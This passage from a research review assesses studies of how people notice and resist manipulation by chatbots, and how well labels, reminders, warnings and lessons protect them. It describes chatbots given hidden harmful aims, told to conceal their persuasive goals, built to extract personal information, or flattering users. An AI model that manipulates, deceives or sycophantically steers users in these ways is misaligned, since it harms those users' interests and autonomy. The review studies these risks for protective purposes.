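In decisions about money, the odds of switching to a harmful option were about four times as high with the chatbot that had a hidden aim as with the helpful one. In emotional decisions, they were about five times as high. The paper's abstract gives figures that would make the difference for money decisions smaller: 35.8% with the helpful chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim. Adding tactics made no detectable difference to these choices.

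Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible when the decision is about money, perhaps because they see AI as objective on such matters. However, people who used the helpful chatbot also made more harmful switches in financial decisions than in emotional ones. The hidden aim had about the same effect on both, increasing harmful switches by 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. The difference between the two kinds of decision may be due more to the particular scenarios than to how people see AI.

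The evidence on who was most susceptible is weak. Sabour and colleagues examined several traits for each kind of decision, so some would probably appear to matter by chance, and each combination of chatbot and kind of decision had only about 39 people. For decisions about money, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches (p = .03). So did people who trusted AI more, but that result could be due to chance (p = .09). For emotional decisions, people who scored higher on normative commitment, which the researchers connect with reciprocity and respect for social norms, made better choices (p = .008).

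These links may not show moderation either. People with low self-esteem might make worse decisions with any chatbot, including a helpful one. A study would show that low self-esteem makes people more vulnerable to manipulation only if its link with harmful choices were stronger when the chatbot had a hidden aim than when it didn't.

The comments on hidden motives are more relevant to persuasion knowledge. Participants mentioned these motives without being asked about them. In the decisions about money, the version with tactics prompted about twice as many such comments as the version with only a hidden aim, but people switched to harmful options about equally often with both. Noticing the motive may not have helped, or the tactics may have persuaded some people and made others more wary, so that the two effects cancelled out. Researchers could test this by comparing the choices of people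 who noticed the motive with those of people who didn't, although people who notice may also be more careful in general.

Most people thought the manipulative chatbots were helpful. In the decisions about money, 87% called the version with a hidden aim helpful and 79% said the same of the version with tactics, compared with 98% for the chatbot that really was helpful. People who rate a chatbot as helpful after it has steered them towards a bad choice are unlikely to be more careful with it next time.

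The choices were hypothetical, so people may have thought about them less than they would with their own money. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people whose health conditions might make the experiment distressing, and these people could be among the most vulnerable to manipulation in ordinary life.

### What users notice

Users can recognise a tactic only if it looks different from what they expect of a chatbot. Shi and colleagues examined this by asking 34 people to compare two replies in each of 11 imaginary conversations. One reply was neutral and the other contained a "dark pattern", a manipulative or deceptive way of steering users.

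Participants readily noticed replies that broke strong social norms, such as those that pretended to come from an authority or started a sexualised role-play. They also noticed commercial bias, intrusive questions, overconfidence and agreement without good reasons. But they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or treated them as normal, because these resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour. This was especially common when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on AI and doubted their own judgement.

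These expectations amount to a folk theory of how chatbots talk. A user who believes chatbots are always polite and complimentary has an innocent explanation for flattery and won't see it as persuasion. That explanation may be true, since training on human ratings could make a chatbot flattering without anyone planning it. But even unintended flattery can affect a user's judgement.

Shi and colleagues' definition of a dark pattern includes behaviour that emerges from training without anyone intending it. The persuasion knowledge model fits such behaviour badly, because it concerns people who recognise that somebody is trying to influence them. A user who watches only for advertising might notice a recommendation for the operator's product but miss the chatbot's tendency to agree with them.

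When asked who was responsible for dark patterns, participants named companies and developers, the model itself, or users, and often said responsibility was shared or unclear. So people who recognise the same manipulative reply can still disagree about whose aims it serves. This could affect how they respond, since someone who blames the company may switch products, while someone who blames the user may just try to write better prompts.

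Participants didn't always reject the dark patterns they noticed. Most resisted replies they saw as deceptive or contrary to what they wanted, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Friestad and Wright's model allows for this, since people can recognise an attempt to influence them and decide that it suits them.

The study had 34 participants, so it is better evidence of what kinds of things people notice than of how many people notice them. Participants also saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, which probably made the manipulation easier to spot than in ordinary use, where there is no second reply for comparison.

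Shi and colleagues cite research suggesting a similar problem on older websites. Subtle dark patterns in a site's design often went unnoticed and more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. Chatbots may be especially suited to subtle influence because they can work it into a pleasant conversation. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot given manipulation tactics relied much more on charm and pleasure than on guilt.

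Friendly behaviour can also get people to reveal things about themselves. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes an experiment in which 502 people tried chatbots built on Mistral and Llama models and learned the experiment's purpose only afterwards. The researchers programmed malicious versions to extract personal information with a direct, user-benefit or reciprocal strategy. Users revealed up to 12.5 times more personal information to the malicious chatbots. The reciprocal strategy, which used sympathy, relatable stories and assurances of confidentiality, was the most effective. Users had very little awareness of the privacy risks.

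*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that learning to spot manipulative language is enough to protect people. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging unnecessary spending. Others had a benign hidden aim, such as pointing out cheaper options, or no hidden aim.

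The researchers then used GPT-4o to score the conversations with existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, was clearly linked to how far people's beliefs changed, and its correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation. The presence of obvious tactics in a conversation was therefore a poor guide to how much a person's beliefs changed.

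A language model, not the participants, scored the conversations, so people wouldn't necessarily do as badly. The researchers also counted changes of belief in either direction, including those unrelated to a hidden aim. But the result suggests that manipulative language is a poor sign of how much influence a chatbot is having. A chatbot could recommend an expensive product in calm, factual language and leave out the cheaper one.

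### Trust in AI and the strength of the argument

A general distrust of AI might protect people even if they can't reliably recognise manipulation. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on this, although it studied a chatbot used to correct false beliefs. In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against the theory with some participants, chosen at random, and discussed something unrelated with the rest. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

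On a 100-point scale, the arguments reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation in one study and 12.3 points more in another. Costello and colleagues tested many factors that might change the effect, including age, education, politics, and familiarity with AI. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently increased it.

Distrust reduced the effect but did not remove it. Among people with minimal trust in AI, the median estimated reduction in belief was 9.8 points, about 60% to 80% of the average effects in the two studies. If this applies to other kinds of persuasion, a chatbot could still have most of its usual influence on people who say they hardly trust AI.

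Trust was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between trusting and distrusting people may explain part of the result. Distrusting people also ended up worse off in this experiment, since they kept more of a false belief. A person who discounts everything a chatbot says will resist good arguments along with bad ones. To protect themselves from manipulation, people have to tell the two apart, which is harder than being suspicious.

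Distrust has a limited effect, perhaps because people can doubt a chatbot's motives and still find its evidence convincing. In *Just the facts*, another study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, the chatbot had no detectable effect when it tried to persuade people without counterevidence. People who said they felt persuaded mostly mentioned its rational, evidence-based approach. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study of 955 people in which such conversations worked whether or not participants recognised the source as an AI.

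This is reassuring only if the evidence is true. People often can't tell an accurate statistic from an invented one during a conversation, and being willing to change their minds in response to evidence doesn't help them do so. Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Willingness to follow evidence could make people easier both to correct and to mislead.

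The kind of trust people have in a chatbot may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, measured trust in an assistant's competence separately from emotional trust. A single question about trust can't show whether the two relate differently to persuasion.

Users can also come to trust a chatbot because its recent answers were truthful. Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, built a quiz game with hints from a language model. Players knew that some hints were misleading, but not how many. They followed about a third of the misleading hints (459 of 1,373). The more truthful hints they had seen earlier in a game, the less likely they were to reject a misleading one.

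Players who saw more truthful hints may have accepted more misleading ones because the truthful hints made them more trusting, but differences in general knowledge could also explain part of this link. Players who answered without a hint sometimes got one anyway, always for a different answer from the one they had chosen. If they had chosen the right answer, this hint had to be misleading. Players who knew more of the answers would therefore have seen fewer truthful hints, and would also have rejected more misleading ones.

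Wilczyński and colleagues also compared games at an event attended mostly by high school students with games at a machine learning conference. Players at the conference were not reliably better at rejecting misleading hints. The 48 games from the conference are too few to rule out a modest benefit of expertise, but there was no sign of a large one.

### Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade

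Telling people about a chatbot's aim gives them persuasion knowledge more directly than hoping they will distrust AI. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

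The chatbots still changed how some people said they would vote. In Canada, a chatbot that argued for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8 percentage points, compared with one that argued for Mark Carney. The effect fell to about 2.9 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris raised the share who said they would vote for her by 3.1 points, compared with one that argued for Donald Trump.

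So knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them does not make people immune. Arguing openly for a candidate is also quite different from pursuing a hidden aim, and people may reasonably change their minds when they hear a good case. But participants had no way to know which of the chatbot's facts were true or what it had left out, and knowing its aim would not give them one.

The experiment can't show how much this awareness reduced the effect because it had no comparison group of people who didn't know. Measuring that requires telling only some people about a chatbot's aim or tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) used this design and found that disclosing manipulation reduced both changes in belief and trust in the chatbot's intentions.

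## Labels, reminders and warnings

If telling people about manipulation makes them harder to manipulate, a company could protect its users with a short on-screen message. Several laws already require messages saying that a chatbot is AI or that it is not a person, but these don't tell users whether the chatbot is trying to change their minds.

A message can only inform people who don't already know what it contains. If it works in no other way, then

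average effect = share of people who learn something new × effect on each of those people

Suppose 2% of users think they are chatting with a person, and learning the truth would make the chatbot 5 points less persuasive to them on a 100-point scale. A label would then reduce the chatbot's average influence by 0.1 points, too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. A message could also work by reminding people of something they know but aren't thinking about, which is one argument for repeating it.

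### Labels on chatbots and written messages

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults a few days before the rule took effect. Each participant discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it and not to reveal this aim. Participants were told that the chatbot was outreach from a campaign. They were randomly assigned to see no label, a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, or the same label with a fuller disclosure of the chatbot's aim.

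Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers' statistical model put the difference at 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08), so any protection from the label must be small. Participants noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, so almost nobody learned anything new from the label. Among people who saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered one.

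People are less likely to recognise AI in a written message than in a chat window. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They randomly labelled the message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Of the readers who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

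The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). This time many people did learn from the label who the author was. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, about 64 percentage points more than the share who guessed AI without a label. Even if the label reduced persuasion by 1.73 points, the most the interval allows, that would be only 1.73 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 2.7 points for each person who learned that AI was the author, so most of the message's influence would remain.

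Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based arguments seem credible whoever wrote them. Their label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some people's distrust. Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. But most proposed laws would require labels on AI text and not on human text, so the comparison between the AI label and no label is more relevant to those laws.

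Earlier research on labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. However, how persuasive people judge an argument to be is different from how much it changes their views, which is what Gallegos and colleagues measured.

### Reminders that a companion is not a person

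Lawmakers have turned to reminders mainly because they worry about companion apps. New York's law (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though it need not appear more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. Operators must tell adults that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours they must repeat this and suggest a break. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required reminders every three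 hours for all users.

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day would see New York's notice only at the start. The repeated reminders go to people in very long conversations, who may be the most attached.

Reminders could help because some users, especially children, may be confused about what they are talking to. The interruption could also help people stop, even if they learn nothing from it. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* lists interrupting extended use among the purposes of New York's law. A reminder might also make a companion seem less human, but that could remove benefits too, since seeing Replika as human was associated with mostly positive social effects in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano.

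Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot may be useless or harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots usually know their companion isn't human, and become attached anyway. People may even confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment.

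Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users get comfort from a companion but are sad that it is artificial, and a reminder at a bad moment could make a lonely person feel lonelier. In the most serious cases, they fear it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this fear partly on individual deaths, which can't show whether reminders make such thoughts more likely. They want research on how to word reminders and when apps should pause them, not an end to all reminders.

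The argument that reminders encourage confiding is less convincing than the argument that they cause distress. If users already know that a companion isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. It would have to work by making them think about the fact more, which could just as easily make them hold back. But a reminder of something people already know can still distress them.

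*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that reminders would reach isolated people. Among 1,131 American users of Character.AI, those with fewer close contacts were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using it, and people who gave this reason reported lower well-being. But the first link was weak, as contacts, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together accounted for about 3% of the variation in who gave that reason. Showing gentler reminders only to people seeking company would also be hard, because just 11.8% called companionship their main purpose, while 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

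The wording matters because a user could agree that a chatbot isn't human and still believe it has feelings, for example that Replika gets lonely. Interviewed in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says New York's reminder also states that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The law's section on notifications doesn't require this, so the required message doesn't address that belief.

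Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a label directly in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the conversation. The banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood and cared for they felt, or how likely they were to use it again.

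This is evidence against a large immediate effect in either direction, at least for typical users. But the conversations had only eight turns, and the researchers didn't recruit people who were attached to a companion or measure distress or dependence. They also cite the 2024 paper *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, so a label may matter more when people don't already know they are talking to AI. A better test would be to follow companion users for several weeks and randomly give them a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, a suggestion to take a break, or neither. Comparing the two messages would show whether any benefit came from the interruption alone.

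### Warnings about flattery and bias

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested warnings about sycophancy. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. Another added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The experiment had 2,610 participants in four groups. The table shows how much each banner changed people's answers, in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

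| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
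| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both warnings about agreement lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither had a statistically significant effect on the last two outcomes, which measure the chatbot's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

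The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 drop in trust in the chatbot's performance. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the intervals for this belief include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings might have had a small but useful effect on it. The results for repairing the relationship are more discouraging, especially for the longer warning, where the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

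Warnings also failed in an experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) on writing assistants that suggest the next words as a person types. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

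The people who got suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion, and it was larger than the effect of reading the list. About three quarters of the people who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

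In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants about the suggestions' bias before they wrote and others immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

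It is unclear how strong the warning was. Naaman describes it as telling people that the AI would be biased, while Science News compares it to ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes. Mistakes could favour either side, so someone warned only of mistakes has no particular reason to adjust their opinion in one direction. The experiment also needed at least four groups (no AI, unwarned, warned before and told afterwards). If these were equal in size, each had about 270 people, which may be too few to rule out a modest benefit.

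### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings about persuasion have produced better results. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It said that besides making honest mistakes, the models can have motives other than giving accurate information, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

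In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the change in their views by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The general warning reduced the change in their views by 3.23 points (p = .053). A more specific version, which also included the side the AI was instructed to argue for, reduced it by 3.50 points (p = .046).

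The two versions did not differ significantly, but the results are consistent with a difference of about 3 points in either direction, so naming the side could still have a worthwhile effect. It might not, because most people can presumably tell which side a chatbot is on after it sends a few messages arguing for a higher minimum wage.

When Orchinik and Rand pooled both experiments, the warnings reduced change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They also report that, in the pooled data, the warnings reduced change by 2.06 points and people who saw no warning changed by 8.42 points. Dividing 2.06 by 8.42 gives a reduction of about 24%, roughly half of 48.1%.

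These numbers are consistent because they are weighted averages on different scales. For the 48.1%, the researchers divided the reduction in each comparison by the change in the matching group without a warning, then averaged the percentages. The other two figures are separate averages of points. Suppose people without a warning move 4 points on housing and 12 on immigration, and a warning halves both changes, by 2 and 6 points. If the average reduction gives housing nine tenths of the weight because its estimate is more precise, it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points. If the average change without a warning weights the topics equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, although the warning halved the change on each topic.

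Something similar probably happened here, since 2.06 points is close to the 1.81 in the larger housing experiment. The percentage better measures how much of the chatbot's influence the warning removed, and the points show how little most people's opinions were affected in absolute terms.

The percentage may even be too low as a measure of persuasion. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle. Some people who give an extreme answer will give a more moderate one a few minutes later even if nobody tries to persuade them. This drift counts as movement towards the chatbot's side, but a warning can't be expected to prevent it.

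General trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points more among people who saw a warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −2.35 to 0.69). Costello and colleagues had found that people who trusted AI less were harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that people can also become harder to persuade while trusting AI about as much as before, so warnings might protect them without putting them off a helpful tool.

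The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment provides further evidence. Their disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue for, what method to use, and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. As the persuasion knowledge model predicts, people who saw the disclosure were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more in their heads. But the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that the reactions made the change smaller. They also can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it was told to hide that aim, which might alarm people more.

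In both studies, participants might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone who has just read that AI can manipulate people may guess that they are supposed to resist, and report less change than occurred. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment included a decision about which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. A wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation for that decision, but it was only one of five measures in the average. The failed warnings in the experiments on flattery and writing assistants are some evidence against this explanation, because they gave participants a similar hint but did not reliably change the opinions they reported. So hints could explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

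It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. Orchinik and Rand asked people for their opinions right after the conversation and report no follow-up. People might remember an argument for weeks but forget the warning that came with it. In everyday use they would also see the same warning many times, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest its effect may weaken as people get used to it.

A warning could also do harm if it makes people resist accurate arguments as much as misleading ones. Suppose nine conversations in ten move people 10 points towards the truth and the tenth moves them 10 points away from it. On average, people move 8 points towards the truth. A warning that halves every effect would halve the damage from the misleading conversation, but it would also reduce the average gain to 4 points. Orchinik and Rand studied political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides,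 so they could not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad.

A specific disclosure could be limited to chatbots whose operators aim to persuade, but it depends on those operators being honest. They also have a reason not to disclose, since participants who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A general warning doesn't require operators to disclose their aims and could appear on every chatbot, including those that give accurate advice. Researchers could test whether people resist accurate and misleading chatbots equally by showing the same warning before conversations with each.

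## Teaching users how language models work

Teaching people how language models work could protect them better than warning them, for example, that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. Someone who understands why chatbots invent things can work out for themselves when to be careful, including in situations that no warning mentions. But people would have to remember the explanation, see that it applies and act on it. Randomised experiments on such lessons can test whether they do.

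### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three videos, each under five minutes long, made for people who knew little about AI. All three had the same narrator and included a passage on how language models learn from huge amounts of text. The machine video also explained next-word prediction, using an unfinished sentence about a favourite summer activity to show how a model arrives at a likely next word, such as "beach". The tool video described uses for language models and gave advice, such as making requests specific. The companion video presented language models as social beings that understand people and compared talking to one with talking to a caring friend.

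The videos follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what something does. For example, one can explain what a chess computer does by describing its circuits, by saying that its makers designed it to win, or by saying that it wants to protect its queen.

In November 2024, 470 Americans watched one of the videos or none, and then rated from 1 to 7 how fully language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for emotional capacities (2.15 vs. 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 vs. 4.47), but not for physiological ones.

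Some of these people may just have repeated what they had heard. But Chen and colleagues still found the difference when they left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and they found the same effect in new participants nine months later. This is stronger evidence than Banks and Li's experiment with 46 people, which couldn't clearly show that a description of a companion changes how much mind people see in it.

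People who watched the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, attributed about as much mind to language models as people who watched no video did. Ratings of emotional capacities were already too low to fall much, but ratings of cognitive capacities were above the middle of the scale, so they could have fallen. A short explanation of how chatbots work therefore doesn't seem to stop people from thinking that chatbots know things and reason. The lesson didn't necessarily fail, since a program that predicts words can still solve problems.

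The machine video made people more confident that they could get language models to do what they want. They rated this ability at 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video. The rating was 5.39 after the tool video, but that video, unlike the machine video, gave advice on how to do this. People who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of language models' mental capacities (4.95, compared with 4.47 for people who saw no video), although the videos gave very different accounts of what a language model is.

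### Agreement with contradictory answers

In a second experiment in August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to new participants and measured whether they relied on a chatbot's answers. The 604 participants, who used chatbots no more than twice a week, watched one video or none. They also answered eight difficult questions from Kim and colleagues' experiment and saw answers to them from the same invented chatbot, Theta.

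All of Theta's answers came with explanations. Half the answers were correct, and half the explanations contradicted themselves, whether or not the answer was correct. One explanation included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, that the Jamaican government had banned diving there, and that tour companies offer dives.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75.5% of the time. The figure was 75.8% for people who saw no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .487).

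The machine video made people less likely to agree with contradictory answers. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the contradictory ones. Those who had seen the machine video agreed with 87.3% and 57.1%. The overall figures include the machine group, so the other three groups must have agreed with about 64% of the contradictory answers on average, about 7 percentage points more than the machine group. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant and detect unreliable output.

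However, less agreement doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Half of the contradictory answers were correct, and anyone who rejects the correct answer to a question with two options gets it wrong. If a lesson reduces agreement with correct and wrong answers by the same amount, then

change in accuracy = (2w − 1) × fall in agreement

where w is the share of contradictory answers that are wrong. In this experiment w was 0.5, so a fall of any size would leave accuracy unchanged. If 70% of contradictory answers were wrong in everyday use, a fall of 7 percentage points would raise accuracy by 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points. The machine video might therefore help people more outside the experiment, where contradictions are probably a better sign of error.

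Overall, participants' suspicion of contradictory answers did not make them more accurate. Across all four groups, they answered 45.1% of questions correctly when Theta was consistent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself. Both figures are below chance because many of the questions had surprising answers.

A contradiction also led participants to spend about 20 seconds longer on a question and made them nearly twice as likely to write a follow-up question (43.4% versus 22.0%). Theta could not reply, so participants could not benefit from asking.

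### Whether people who see a mind rely on it more

Chen and colleagues also tested whether mind attribution predicts reliance. Participants in the second experiment rated ten mental capacities. Five were cognitive: reasoning, doing computations, knowing things, remembering things and having intelligence. The other five were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, which the researchers called emotional although none of them is an emotion.

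People who gave higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often (p = .010), but the other ratings had no clear link to agreement (p = .224). Each extra point of cognitive rating was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing. If people with a given rating agree with 75% of answers, this corresponds to 78% agreement among people who rate one point higher and 83% among those who rate three points higher.

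This suggests that some beliefs about a chatbot's mind matter more than others for reliance on its answers. If you think a chatbot knows things and can reason, you have much more reason to accept what it tells you about South America's population than if you think it has intentions or is aware of itself. For factual questions, attributing a mind to a chatbot may predict reliance mostly because it includes beliefs about competence.

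The analysis was exploratory, and because it combined correct and wrong answers, it measured reliance in general rather than over-reliance. Some participants also rated Theta's answers before they rated the mental capacities of language models, which may have changed their beliefs. Among people who saw the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 for those who had not yet used Theta's answers and 5.41 for those who had. The tool group showed a similar difference.

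These beliefs may still have a causal effect on reliance, even though the companion video did not increase it. In the first experiment, that video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the correlation were entirely causal, that increase would raise agreement from 75.5% to about 77%. The experiment could not detect such a small change, because the estimate for each group was uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. Even if the beliefs do affect reliance, they could be a poor target for a lesson, since a convincing video would change behaviour very little.

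### Cover letters with more mistakes

Rismani and colleagues gave people a more detailed lesson about one program. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever participants pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the letter. Participants could also type instructions in a separate box. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

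Half the participants, chosen at random, watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that had the same content but also explained how the assistant worked. It used examples to show that a language model generated the suggestions, that the program filtered them, and how the instructions and the letter so far affected them. People who saw the longer video did better on three questions about how the assistant worked, so they had probably gained a better structural model.

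Rismani and colleagues expected the participants who got the longer lesson to accept fewer flawed suggestions and make fewer mistakes in their letters. Instead, their letters had more mistakes per word, as measured by the writing checker Grammarly, with a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter from this group would have more mistakes per word than one from the other group about 68% of the time.

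With only 24 people in each group, this estimate is very imprecise. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the lesson's effect could be trivial or very large. The researchers also used a one-sided test, although the difference was in the opposite direction to their prediction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .025, still below the usual threshold of .05.

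An exploratory analysis suggested that people with the longer lesson also accepted more flawed suggestions per word they wrote (p < .05). A higher share of the suggestions they accepted contained mistakes, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .084). Rismani and colleagues did not correct these tests for multiple comparisons. They compared the groups on about 16 outcomes, so chance alone would be expected to produce about one result below .05. They had planned to compare mistakes in the finished letters, so that result deserves more weight than the exploratory ones.

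The result went the other way in the pilot study, which had eight participants. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had the shorter lesson, compared with 11% for people who had the longer one. Eight people are too few to show which lesson is better, but the researchers used the pilot's large difference to choose the main experiment's sample size. As a result, the main experiment was too small to measure a modest effect reliably.

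The groups also differed in native language, which could affect spelling and grammar. Sixteen of the 24 people with the shorter lesson were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 with the longer one. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that native language explained who accepted flawed suggestions, but such a small study could easily miss an effect. Mistakes that participants typed themselves also counted against the finished letters.

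The longer video's effect may have come from its length rather than its content. People could have been more tired after nine minutes than after four, or more impressed by a program with so much to explain. Giving the other group five extra minutes of unrelated material would have helped rule this out.

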